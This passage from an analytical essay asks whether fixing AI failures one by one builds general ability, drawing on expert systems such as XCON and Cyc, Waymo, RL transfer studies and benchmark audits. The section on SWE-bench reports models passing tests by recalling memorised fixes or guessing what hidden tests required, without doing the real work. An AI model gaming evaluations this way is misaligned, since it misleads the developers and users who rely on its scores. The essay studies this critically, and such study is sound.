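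The team tried to automate part of the work with a second program, TEIRESIAS, which pointed out gaps in the rules and helped specialists correct them. The team considered the experiment highly successful, but the specialists never routinely used the whole program.

### XCON

The best-documented commercial case is XCON, originally called R1. Digital Equipment Corporation let customers choose the parts of their computers, so most orders were unique. XCON checked each order, added any missing parts and drew diagrams of how the roughly 90 components fitted together.

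John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University wrote the first version. In *The Formative Years*, he recalls that the prototype could configure simple orders and that he guessed it had about half the knowledge it needed, when it actually had about a third. Special cases took twice as many rules as the basic job.

Experts could often supply the missing knowledge only after they saw XCON make a mistake. For two parts of the job, they swore that they had already told McDermott everything relevant, and they were wrong. A single mistake usually led to several new rules, one to correct it and others for related situations that the expert thought of during the discussion. So one failure did lead to improvements elsewhere, but the expert did the generalising. People also did the generalising in 1980, when McDermott's colleagues rewrote the program and cut the number of rules by a third, partly by replacing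 several specific rules with a general one.

| Date | Rules | State of the program |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | 250 | Prototype for simple orders |
| September 1979 | 750 | Special cases added |
| June 1980 | 500 | Rewritten with less redundancy |
| December 1980 | 850 | Errors corrected and new duties added |
| 1984 | 2,500 | In use for all VAX-11 computers made in the US |
| 1987 | 6,200 | About half the rules changing every year |

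XCON did well in its formal test in late 1979, making 12 mistakes on 50 orders, most of them in details that human configurers did not work out. But in real use, from May to December 1980, factory staff filed problem reports on about 40% of orders. The causes fell about equally into five groups, three of which involved faults in XCON's rules or its data on components. XCON was therefore at fault in roughly a quarter of all orders, though people at Digital had expected it to get at least 90% right. McDermott attributed this to XCON having processed only a tiny fraction of the possible orders.

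Only about 100 of the 350 rules that the team added in the second half of 1980 corrected such errors. The rest let XCON perform new tasks, such as planning where the cabinets would stand in a customer's room. These additions required almost no changes to the existing rules, so at this size the program was still easy to extend.

That did not last. *R1 And Beyond*, by Polit, a Digital employee, describes maintenance as probably the largest cost of an expert system. Digital's own staff needed about a year and much help from Carnegie Mellon to take over the work. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports that XCON still performed satisfactorily but was becoming harder to change. Half of its 6,200 rules changed every year, so the staff had to revise about 60 a week. Digital was writing a successor in a new rule language to make changes easier.

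XCON therefore supports only part of the whack-a-mole objection. Fixing one failure after another did make the program an expert at this job. By 1986 it had processed 80,000 orders with 95–98% accuracy, and one estimate put the savings at $25 million a year. But Digital kept bringing out new products, so the fixes never ended, and thousands of rules about computer parts brought the program no closer to doing any other job.

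### Cyc and the first step

Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, observe that programs like MYCIN focus on a single task, and that their rules often don't specify where their knowledge ends. A medical program might diagnose an infection in a rusty car if someone typed in suitable answers. AI researcher Douglas Lenat thought such programs lacked common sense, and in 1984 he started Cyc to supply it.

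Cyc's staff wrote down facts so obvious that no encyclopedia mentions them, such as that people have to be awake to eat, or that half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter but half a table is not a table. Lenat (1995) reported in *CYC* that the project had taken 100 person-years of work and that the staff had entered about a million such assertions by hand.

Entering Cyc's knowledge by hand was meant to be temporary. Lenat predicted that once Cyc knew enough, it would learn by reading and running its own experiments (Liu, 2025, *Obituary for Cyc*). Building Cyc took $200 million and 2,000 person-years, and it eventually held about 30 million assertions, but the breakthrough Lenat predicted did not happen.

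The pace of the work also suggests that Cyc did not start to teach itself. The first million assertions took about 100 person-years, or 10,000 per person-year, and the next 29 million took about 1,900 person-years, or roughly 15,000 per person-year. These totals are rough, and some of the labour went into software, but the pace should have increased far more if Cyc had begun to learn from books.

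Cyc could still do useful things. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a version that found a possible case of insider dealing. Cyc inferred that two people knew each other because an organisation chart showed they had sat next to each other years earlier. The same common sense is useful well beyond finance, so Cyc's assertions could combine to help with new tasks. But Cyc could deduce only what its assertions already implied. For a medical application, developers still had to add new information and build a new way to enter questions. Liu finds no evidence that Cyc had general intelligence, and adds that the secrecy of Lenat's company made matters worse.

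The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus warned that projects like this can commit the "first step fallacy", an idea he took from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. The fallacy is to treat an early success as the first step towards a distant goal without knowing that the path leads there. Dreyfus compared it to climbing a hill and expecting to reach the sky by carrying on. A million assertions would have been a thirtieth of the way to Cyc's goal if 30 million were enough, but nobody had reason to think any number would be.

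The same warning applies to anyone who counts fixed failures and concludes that general AI is getting closer, but it is not evidence that fixing failures can't lead there. Dreyfus went further, writing in 2012 that there was no reason to think AI research was making any progress towards its goal. That claim is hard to defend under the economic definition of general AI, now that coding agents can complete software projects that would take a person months. A better test than the number of fixes is whether each new skill takes less work than the last, which was hardly the case with XCON and Cyc.

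### Language processing and the bitter lesson

For decades, translating a text, analysing the grammar of a sentence and answering questions were separate research problems. Teams built a different program for each, at first with handwritten rules and later with statistics and training data made for that task. A single pretrained language model can now do all three on request.

This history favours general training over piecemeal work. Developers built the general model by training it to predict varied text, which gave it the separate skills, rather than by connecting a translation program to a grammar program. Supporters of varied training can reasonably cite this, as they do GPT-3, but it doesn't support the idea that fixes that stay narrow will together produce general intelligence.

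Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argues in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that the same pattern runs through 70 years of AI research. Building human knowledge into a system helps at first and satisfies the researcher, he writes, but progress then levels off, and the breakthrough eventually comes from general methods that make use of more computing power, above all search and learning. The program that beat the world chess champion in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. The same happened in Go about 20 years later. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract.

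Sceptics can use this against targeted fixes, because a fix also puts human knowledge into a system. Sutton wants agents that can discover things as people do, not agents "which contain what we have discovered". Worked examples written by experts come close to what he rejects. RL is closer to what he recommends, because the model must discover for itself how to succeed, although people still choose what it practises.

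Human-made data also played a part in some of the successes Sutton cites. The speech recognition systems that eventually won learned from huge sets of recordings of people. They outperformed systems built on researchers' theories of how recognition ought to work. Training on a large and varied collection of tasks is therefore compatible with the bitter lesson, provided that more computing power keeps improving what the model learns from them.

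Chess and Go also suit general methods unusually well, because a computer can generate unlimited reliable practice for them, which nobody can do for the biologist's slides. Where practice is this scarce, human knowledge may stay useful for longer than it did in games.

### Driverless cars

Driving is a good test of fixing failures one at a time because much of the difficulty lies in rare events, such as a mattress on the motorway or a police officer waving traffic through a red light. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of rare event and a car meets each kind once in 10 million miles. On average, it will meet one of them every 1,000 miles. Fixing how the car handles one kind makes almost no difference, but fixing 9,000 means it meets one it can't handle only every 10,000 miles. Developers could therefore fix one case after another for years and still not have a car that was safe without a driver.

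Google started its driverless car project in 2009. The project became the company Waymo, which opened fully driverless rides to the public in the Phoenix area in 2020. Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, reports that the service had reached 14 cities by September 2026. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, gives the regulator's data for that month, when Waymo's cars completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California alone, or about 51,000 a day.

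Limits on where the cars drive clearly account for part of this success. Bloomberg's estimates of the service areas, relayed by Herger (2026) in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat*, range from about 130 square kilometres in Dallas to more than 900 in Phoenix. Twelve of the areas total roughly 3,900 square kilometres, well under a thousandth of the area of the United States. These limits let the company prepare for local roads and leave out places it is not ready for. A car that meets something it cannot handle can also stop and get advice from remote staff. The developers therefore did not have to fix every rare case before starting the service.

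It is much harder to tell how much of the rest came from individual fixes and how much from general learning. The speed of expansion is weak evidence of general learning. The first city took 11 years, but Waymo opened three at once in September 2026. The following month it added nearly 250 square miles in five areas within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*), about a sixth of the total for the twelve areas above. If each place had needed its own full set of fixes, expansion would probably have stayed slow. But more money, more cars and easier permits could also have sped it up.

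Waymo is evidence against Patel's claim that skills built in beforehand cannot automate even one job. Its cars carry paying passengers, and each car doesn't have to learn from its own experience the way a new taxi driver does. But driving suits this approach unusually well, because the rules are similar from one city to the next and the cost of a fix can be spread over millions of rides. Waymo therefore provides little evidence about work that only one laboratory needs. Its approach also produces a single skill, so even a car that could drive anywhere would be unable to do other work.

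### Rules and weights

The comparison between Mechanize and expert systems is strongest in the engineers' work. A Mechanize engineer, like a MYCIN knowledge engineer, looks for something the program gets wrong, works out what it lacks, and runs it repeatedly to check. In both cases people supply the expertise, and they have to supply more when the program's task changes.

XCON is a weaker precedent for the difficulty of getting knowledge from experts, because today's experts have less to explain. XCON could use only knowledge that somebody had put into words, and experts often could not do that until they saw a mistake. Now an expert can demonstrate a job while software records it, or developers can build a grader that identifies good results without specifying how to reach them. This helps most where software can check the result, since a rubric for good taste in editing still requires somebody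 to define good taste.

The comparison is weakest on what a fix can affect. An XCON rule about connecting a terminal did nothing unless its exact conditions were met, and a person had to write any broader rule. A fix to a language model changes weights that the model also uses for other work, so it can improve performance on tasks that nobody had in mind. For example, practice on search filters made Pandya and colleagues' model better at choosing dates. Although XCON's history is good evidence of what happens when developers have to add skills one at a time, it gives little reason to think that neural networks have to gain skills that way.

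Shared weights also make some repairs harder. When Digital stopped selling a component, an engineer could search for the rules that mentioned it and delete them. A language model doesn't store a fact or habit in a rule that an engineer can look up, so developers usually have to train the model again or correct it in the prompt. New training can also damage other skills, and developers may not find out unless they test those skills.

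## How far training on one task improves others

To find out how a fix affects other skills, researchers train a model on one kind of task and test it on kinds left out of the training. Any improvement on those is called transfer, and it determines *k*, the average number of other skills that a fix adds.

Raw gains can mislead. Five percentage points is a lot on a test where direct training adds six, and very little where direct training adds sixty. A more useful number is

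transfer share = gain on task B from training on task A / gain on task B from training on task B

If the share is 100%, a developer who has trained on A doesn't need a separate fix for B. If it is zero for every pair of skills, each skill needs its own fix, which is the assumption behind the whack-a-mole objection. Adding up one fix's shares over all other skills gives a rough value of *k*.

### Five small worlds

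In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) used two of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, with 3 and 7 billion weights, and five text environments: a shopping site, a search engine for answering questions, a crafting game, a household and a grid world. They trained each model in one environment at a time and tested it in all five.

Within an environment, training on easy tasks improved performance on hard tasks almost as much as training on the hard tasks did. The larger model completed 17.4% of the hard shopping tasks before training, 77.5% after training on only the easy ones, and 81.4% after training on the hard ones. The transfer share, which is the gain from easy-task training divided by the gain from hard-task training, was therefore 94%.

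Transfer between environments was weak. Training raised scores in the practised environment by 15 to 79 points, but in the other four by only about 3.4 points on average. For the larger model, the average transfer share was about 12%. Adding up the shares across the other four environments gives a *k* of roughly 0.5, which means that each fix yielded a total of about half of one other skill.

Individual results varied widely around the average. Practice with the search engine raised the shopping score from 28.6% to 47.1%, about a third of the gain from practicing shopping itself. Before training, the model tended to paste the whole instruction into the search box. Afterwards, it searched for the key details, which also helps with shopping. Practice in the grid world cut the shopping score to 10.3%. The grid world lists the valid actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues think the model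 came to depend on that list, which the shopping task doesn't provide.

Transfer can be much larger when the task stays the same and only the software changes. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a model that learns to predict how software will respond to an agent's actions. Reinforcement learning on command-line sessions alone raised its score on those sessions by 14.2 points. It also raised the model's scores by 11.5 points for software engineering, 11.8 for web search and 5.0 for a standard way of calling tools, though this training included none of them.

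The paper attributes these gains to general knowledge of how actions and errors play out. But they appeared within the first ten training steps, and the model had not been trained to predict such outcomes before, so some of the early improvement may have come from learning what the task was. That would help in all four kinds of software.

### Do small gains add up?

Even a transfer share of 12% would matter if it held across thousands of skills, because a model might learn something it had never practised from the combined effect of a hundred such fixes. The effect would be much less important if the model learned the same few habits from every fix.

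*Agent-World* (2026) tested this by increasing the number of training environments in steps from 0 to 1,978. The average score on four tests of software tool use, including database work and airline customer service, rose from 18.4% to 38.5%. The gains were large up to 500 environments and smaller after that. The benefits of different environments therefore seem to overlap considerably, though adding more still helped at nearly 2,000. Because all four tests involved tool use, the result concerns new tasks of a familiar kind.

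A larger set of environments may also contain more practice problems, which could explain some of the gain. Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) kept the number of problems fixed in *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data*. They trained one copy of Qwen3-8B on 20,000 machine-written problems of a single type, writing a program that turns given inputs into given outputs. They trained another copy on 5,000 of these and 5,000 each of three other types: predicting a program's output, finding an input that produces a given output, and finding an input that makes a program fail a test.

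The copy trained on four types of problem did better than the copy trained on one type on two mathematics tests, Math500 and AIME 2024, although neither had practised mathematics in this training. It also beat a copy trained on 25,000 real problems from programming contests. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B gave the same result. Raising the number of real problems from 25,000 to 81,000 hardly improved Qwen's scores. On programming problems, the copy trained on four types did slightly worse than the copy trained on one type on the first attempt, but better when given ten attempts at each problem.

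When the team added 20,000 machine-written problems of the single type to the real ones, mathematics scores improved for Llama and a larger Qwen model, but stayed level or fell slightly for Qwen3-8B. This suggests that adding machine-written problems was not always enough and that the variety of tasks mattered. The study shows the mathematics scores only as curves, so it is better evidence of the direction of the effect than of its size. The training task was also closer to mathematics than the word "code" suggests, because working out by hand what a program will print is a kind of calculation.

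### Picking up a knife after practising on spatulas

Patel's robotics example left open whether a robot trained in a thousand homes would manage in the next one. Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, tested something close to this in simulation. They started with a general robot-control model that grasped and lifted household objects in about 30% of attempts, then let it practise on between 1 and 144 tasks, each combining one object with one room.

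The held-out tests used either the practised objects in new rooms or six objects that never appeared in training. After practice on a single task, the model improved at most modestly in new rooms and became worse with new objects. After practice on more tasks, the best methods improved on the original model by up to 58 points in new rooms and up to 39 points with new objects.

The kind of variety mattered too. Practising with one object in up to 16 rooms hardly improved the model's handling of new objects. Practising with many objects, each in one room, helped with both new objects and new rooms, presumably because different objects require different grips.

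Training on one object also helped more with similar objects. The model became much better at picking up forks and knives once its training included spatulas, which require a similar motion, and stopped improving when later additions were unlike cutlery. On wine bottles, the method with the largest overall gains succeeded only 12% of the time after training on 144 tasks, well below the untrained model's rate.

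Transfer depended heavily on how the model was trained. Training it to imitate its own successful attempts produced little transfer. The successful methods also trained a critic, a second network that estimates how well an action will turn out. One of them used the critic to choose among 32 possible actions, without changing the robot model's weights, and reached about 44% on wine bottles. Transfer may therefore fail because of the training method, even when the tasks have something in common.

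All of these tasks involved grasping and lifting. On a second, far more varied set of simulated tasks, the team found forgetting but no gains on tasks left out of training. The results support the idea that a robot trained in many homes can cope with a new one, but they give no sign that grasping practice would help a robot fold laundry.

### Why mathematics improves whatever the training

In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a 4-billion-weight model, each on 5,000 problems from one of four subjects, then tested every copy on all four. The science problems were multiple-choice questions. In the logic problems, the model had to work out who was lying and who was telling the truth, and the puzzles were of 36 other types. The table gives the gains in percentage points.

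| Training | Mathematics test | Science test | Logic test | Puzzle test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 25.7 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 3.8 |
| Science | 20.8 | 27.3 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Logic | 24.2 | 13.4 | 76.6 | 3.4 |
| Puzzles | 18.2 | 18.5 | 12.8 | 26.7 |

Training a model on logic puzzles about liars and truth-tellers improved its mathematics almost as much as training it on mathematics did. Training on other subjects produced only 5% to 17% of the improvement in logic that training on logic did. How much training transfers between two subjects can therefore depend heavily on which one the model is trained on.

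Yang and colleagues suggest that pretraining explains the difference. The model's pretraining data included a great deal of mathematics, and training on almost any reasoning task helped it use that knowledge better. The data probably included far fewer of the logic and puzzle problems, so training on other tasks had less knowledge to bring out. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), a survey of RL environments, likewise concludes that transfer is strong for mathematics, code and science, which are common in pretraining, and minimal for abstract logic.

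This makes mathematics a weaker test of transfer. After any kind of RL, a model may begin to write out its steps and finish its answers properly, which would raise mathematics scores in every experiment. Sancaktar and colleagues' comparison partly avoids the problem, because all their models had RL and those with varied training still did better. But AI's advances in mathematics, including the proofs of famous open problems in 2026, are a poor guide to how far skills spread in subjects people have written little about.

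The same training can have opposite effects on two models. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained a Qwen model and Google's Gemma 3 on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both became better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. Results from one family of models, such as the Qwen models used in most of these experiments, may therefore not hold for others.

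### How practice can make a model worse

Cheng and colleagues explain both the gains and the losses by dividing a solution into two steps. The model chooses a strategy, such as searching through every possibility or reducing the problem to an equation, and then carries it out. RL makes the strategies that worked in training more likely. That change carries over to a new problem to the extent that the model represents the new problem like the ones it practised. For a single practised task, their result is

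new preference ∝ old preference × (change in preference on the practised task)^*c*

Here *c* measures how similar the two problems look to the model. The model then rescales the preferences to add up to 100%.

Suppose practice raises a model's use of strategy A from 20% to 80% and lowers its use of strategy B from 80% to 20%, so the preferences change by factors of 4 and 1/4. On a new problem with *c* = 0.5, the factors become 2 and 1/2. If the model used to choose each strategy half the time on that problem, it now chooses A 80% of the time. Its performance improves without practice on the new problem if A works there. But if only B works, the model gets worse because it learned to favor A, even though that was correct for the task it practiced.

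The grid world's effect on shopping fits this account. *Gym-V* (2026), a study of visual tasks, likewise found that its worst cases came from a default strategy that works in one game but is wrong in another. Among its six task categories, training on geometry helped the others least and sometimes harmed them. A fix may therefore do the most damage on a new task that looks like a practised one but needs a different approach.

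Cheng and colleagues also compared solutions to 240 questions before and after training, with 16 attempts at each. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. In 12.7% of its attempts, the trained model used a strategy that the original model had not tried on that question. Those strategies were not necessarily new to the model, because a strategy that the original model uses 2% of the time would be missing from 16 attempts about 72% of the time.

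If RL mostly changes how often a model uses strategies it already has, training on one task can improve many others only where pretraining has supplied strategies that help with them. But choosing better among existing strategies can still let the model solve more problems in practice. On a planning task that Qwen could rarely do, training on mathematics raised the share of problems it solved at least once in 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%.

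Training on one task sometimes lowers scores on others by an acceptably small amount. When *CARE-RL* (2026) trained a small model only on mathematics, its mathematics score rose from 53.5 to 61.7, while its scores for conversation and following instructions fell by an average of 1.0. But losses can accumulate when a developer fixes one failure after another. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, a model trained on science and then mathematics dropped from 38.3% to 25.4% on science. Training on mathematics first brought the science score to 40.8%.

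Training on several subjects together often keeps a model from losing old skills. Training on a mixture of mathematics, science and logic gave a logic score of 95.4%, compared with 88.1% for logic alone, though it lowered the mathematics score by about two points. Xi and colleagues found little forgetting even when they trained a model on one environment after another. After learning to shop, their model learned the crafting game and lost only 0.2 points on shopping. So new fixes do not have to undo old ones, but developers have to keep testing the old skills and may have to keep training the model on them.

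How far training transfers also depends on the environment. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) finds that training transfers better from environments that show the agent a lot of information about their state and require more planning. In the six negotiation games of *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026), practice in one game helped most in others with a similar interaction structure. Practice in a marketplace made the model an expert trader but did not improve its results in the other games on average, and practice in arranging calendars made it worse at some other negotiations. A lab that buys environments only for the skill each one teaches could therefore overlook much of the benefit or harm to other skills.

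### Taking hacking out of the training data

The models in these experiments were much smaller than the leading labs' systems, and most had between 3 and 35 billion weights. Two results from 2026 give some indication of transfer in larger models, though neither came from a controlled experiment.

The Chinese lab Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro to limit misuse. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor had scored 33%, so the model kept about five sixths of its improvement without the material that most directly taught hacking.

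This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that each skill needs its own training data. But hacking is close to ordinary software work. A programmer who can read unfamiliar code, find bugs and use a command line already has many of the skills an attacker needs, and Moonshot had good reason to keep training those skills. The filter may also have missed some attack material. The result is good evidence of transfer between closely related skills but provides little evidence about distant ones.

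The comparison with the predecessor also needs care, because the two models came out three months apart and may differ in many ways besides the removed data. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives July 16 as the release date of Kimi K3. The removal also did more harm than the 9.5-point drop suggests, since the share of failures doubled from 9.5% to 19%.

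The other result concerns a skill that seems much further from the text and code that people mainly use language models for. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the testing firm Artificial Analysis had general-purpose language models control a simulated humanoid in ten tasks. The best of them, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes.

The humanoid test cannot establish that skill with text and code produced skill with robots. Pretraining text can include programs that control robots, manuals for simulators and research papers on movement, and OpenAI may also have deliberately trained the model on simulated robots. To measure transfer, researchers would have to remove all of this from the training data and retrain the model, which is roughly what Moonshot did for hacking. The humanoid result does show that a general model can be useful in a field without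 being built for it, which is enough for some practical purposes.

### One number for forty benchmarks

People who think models have a growing general ability often cite a different kind of evidence, that models good at one benchmark tend to be good at others. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean that two benchmarks ranked the models identically. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and still 0.68 for those in different categories.

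Epoch AI uses this agreement to merge many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, explain the method, which resembles chess ratings. Each model has one number for its capability, *C*, and each benchmark has a difficulty, *D*, and a slope, *a*. An S-shaped curve connects them, which in its simplest form is

expected score = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

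A model whose capability (*C*) equals the benchmark's difficulty (*D*) is expected to score 50%. With a slope (*a*) of 1, a model two units above that level should score 88%, and a model two units below it should score 12%. The program looks for the values of *C*, *D* and *a* that best reproduce the known scores. Ho and colleagues did this for about 200 models and 40 benchmarks. The method can compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models' scores link the tests they did take.

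The method assumes that one number can describe a model's capability, which Ho and colleagues call an oversimplification. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* separately measures how much a single factor can explain, by finding the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models. That sum captures about half of the variation, and every benchmark has a positive weight in it. The rest reflects particular strengths and weaknesses, as well as noise.

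The intervals on such a scale are also less meaningful than the order. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no existing measure guarantees that each additional unit means the same improvement in ability. The transfer shares above have the same problem. They can distinguish near-complete transfer from almost none, but a share of 40% isn't necessarily twice as much transfer as 20%.

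Even a perfect correlation between benchmark scores would not prove transfer, because scores on ten skills could rise together even if the skills had no effect on one another (*k* = 0). For example, one lab might buy 100 training tasks for each skill and have its model score 40% on all ten. A richer lab might buy 1,000 for each and score 60%, and a third might buy 10,000 and score 80%. The three models would rank in the same order on all ten benchmarks, and a single factor, the size of the training budget, would explain all the differences between their scores.

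Real labs do something similar, because they all train on mathematics, code, science and computer use at the same time. Epoch AI notes that benchmarks covering a long period also show higher correlations, because models released years apart differ on almost any task. Conversely, if every current model had the same general ability, their scores might hardly correlate at all, no matter how much transfer had contributed to it.

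Human test scores show a similar pattern. The psychologist Charles Spearman observed in 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed general intelligence as the cause. A model may instead do well on many tests because it was trained for each one separately, which is less plausible for people. This is why Chollet argues that skill is weaker evidence of intelligence in a machine. Only an experiment that changes the training for one skill and leaves the rest alone can distinguish general ability from separate training.

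### What a task demands

ADeLe, a method from researchers at Microsoft, Princeton University and the Universitat Politècnica de València, describes a model's abilities in more detail than a single index. It rates each test question on 18 scales, including several kinds of reasoning and knowledge. A question about a thrown ball might require a lot of spatial reasoning but little knowledge of history. ADeLe then scores the model's ability on each scale by comparing these ratings with the model's right and wrong answers.

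For example, two models could have the same overall index even if one had broad knowledge and weak reasoning and the other the reverse. Their ADeLe profiles would differ, and they could be expected to fail on different new tasks. Microsoft's *ADeLe* says the method can predict performance on new tasks and connect failures to particular weaknesses. The *ADELE technical blog* adds that the ratings show whether a benchmark tests the abilities its designers intended.

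If ADeLe's 18 scales can predict whether a model will succeed on unfamiliar questions, those questions do not test thousands of unrelated skills. This counts against the strongest version of the whack-a-mole objection, but only for work that resembles the tests. The first version of ADeLe covers text questions and leaves out work that involves tools, images or a particular company's habits.

The profiles are also weak evidence of transfer. Larger models scored higher mainly on knowledge, whereas models that reason at length scored higher on logic, on learning and abstraction, and on understanding other people's minds. Developers train reasoning models heavily on mathematics and code, so the improvement in social understanding may have come from that training. But the models also differ in other ways, so the profiles cannot establish what caused the improvement.

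### Transfer falls with distance

The controlled experiments agree better when their results are ordered by how much changes between training and testing. Zhang and colleagues' distinction between tasks and environments is a useful start. A test with new goals but the same rules is closer to the training than a test with new rules. The table gives transfer shares calculated from the published scores, including one from Pandya and colleagues' practice pages for website controls.

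| Practised | Tested | What changed | Transfer share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy shopping tasks | Hard shopping tasks | Difficulty only | 94% |
| Search filters | Date pickers | The control on the page | 84% |
| Answering questions by search | Shopping | The site and the goal, but both need searches | 32% |
| Mathematics | Logic problems | The subject and the method | 12% |
| Moving through a grid world | Shopping | Nearly everything, including how to find valid actions | −32% |
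| Logic problems | Mathematics | The subject and the method | 94% |

The last row is the exception. The distance between logic and mathematics is the same in both directions, but the model had read far more mathematics than logic before the experiment began. The effect of a fix on another subject depends on how far that subject is from everything the model has learned, including in pretraining. A fix can therefore improve a subject far from the training task if the model already has the relevant knowledge.

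How much a gain on one task carries over to another also depends on whether the same approach works on both. The search engine and the shop look different, but a well-chosen query helps in both. A task can also look familiar yet need an approach that training has made the model less likely to use.

On this evidence, *k* is well above zero for an average fix, but most of the additional skills improved are closely related to the one trained. A thousand fixes for office software may teach a model to handle most office software but leave it little better at negotiating. A thousand fixes spread over many kinds of work should improve a much wider range of skills, as the experiments with varied code problems and household objects suggest. Such training could improve the broader skills that the biologist's slides require, but it could not teach the model the lab's own way of preparing them, because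 practice elsewhere doesn't contain that information.

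## Whether gains hold up outside the benchmarks

Researchers measured almost all of this transfer with benchmarks, so the results depend on how good those benchmarks are. A model can score well without having the ability a benchmark is meant to measure. If its training data included the questions and answers, it may have memorized them, a problem researchers call contamination. If a developer instead trained it on thousands of similar questions, it may overfit to the format and become good at little besides that style of question. Faulty questions also distort scores, often lowering them because correct answers can be marked wrong.

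These problems matter for the whack-a-mole objection because a benchmark is also a list of failures for developers to fix. If the fixes raise the score and change nothing else, people can easily mistake rising scores for growing general ability.

### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

For about a year and a half, AI companies routinely used SWE-bench Verified to measure how well their models could program. Its 500 problems come from 12 open-source Python projects. For each problem, the model receives a description of a bug or missing feature and the code before the fix, and it passes if its changes satisfy tests it cannot see. OpenAI released the set in August 2024 after software engineers had screened the problems. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

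OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and the audit found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In one, the hidden tests required a function called `get_annotation`, but the problem description never mentioned that name, so a working solution that used another name failed. The 82 faulty problems make up 16% of the benchmark, well above the 5–10% that Epoch AI had estimated, and there may be more among the problems OpenAI didn't audit.

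The audit also found contamination. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them could be passed only by adding a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the fact that the Django project had added this parameter in a later version. OpenAI then used another model to test GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for memory of the benchmark, and all three could reproduce some of the original fixes or problem descriptions. The 31 problems are worth 6.2 percentage points, so memory alone could produce a rise as large as the 6 points the best score had gained in the previous six months.

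OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of those tasks were broken too and withdrew the recommendation. A model that solved every sound task and no broken ones would score about 70%, so roughly ten points of the best score must have come from broken tasks. By OpenAI's counts, only 4–9% of the benchmark's tasks have tests so lax that incomplete work passes, so the best model must also have passed some tasks that were broken in other ways, perhaps by guessing or remembering what the tests required.

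Even a sound test checks less than an employer would. Four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 AI-written changes without being told who or what had written them. They would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests. That figure is adjusted for the maintainers' strictness, since they accepted only 68% of the human-written fixes that the projects had adopted. Some of the AI's changes didn't solve the problem or broke other code. Others ignored the project's standards, a weakness that Mechanize's engineers also look for.

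The maintainers judged work by models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer would normally revise the work after a review. The maintainers' verdict shows that test scores overstated how much finished work these models produced, but the models may have been able to do better.

### ARC-AGI, a test designed to resist practice

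ARC-AGI is the best-documented case of developers catching up with a test of unfamiliar problems. Chollet designed its puzzles so that a model could not prepare by memorising answers, and ARC Prize has since published two more versions of the test.

| Version | What the test-taker has to do | Early score | Best score by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Find the rule that turns one coloured grid into another, from a few examples | about 20% (2020 contest) | 98.5% |
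| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | The same, but with several rules or steps to combine | 24% (2025 contest) | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | Play an unfamiliar game without being told its rules or goal | 0.5% (at release) | 100% |

The latest scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*, and ARC Prize's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), covers most of the earlier history. People find the first version of ARC-AGI easy. According to *ARC Prize 2025*, two testers scored 97% and 98% on its private puzzles. Language models did badly for years, even as developers gave them more data and computing power. Scores rose once systems began to adapt to each puzzle as they worked on it. The leading method in the 2024 contest briefly trained the model on the puzzle's own examples and reached 53.5%. OpenAI's reasoning models adapted by working through each puzzle at length.

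Those methods are useful for much more than grid puzzles, but labs probably also trained later models on such puzzles. A lab can have a model generate and check millions of its own practice puzzles, enough to cover most of what a private test of the same kind could contain.

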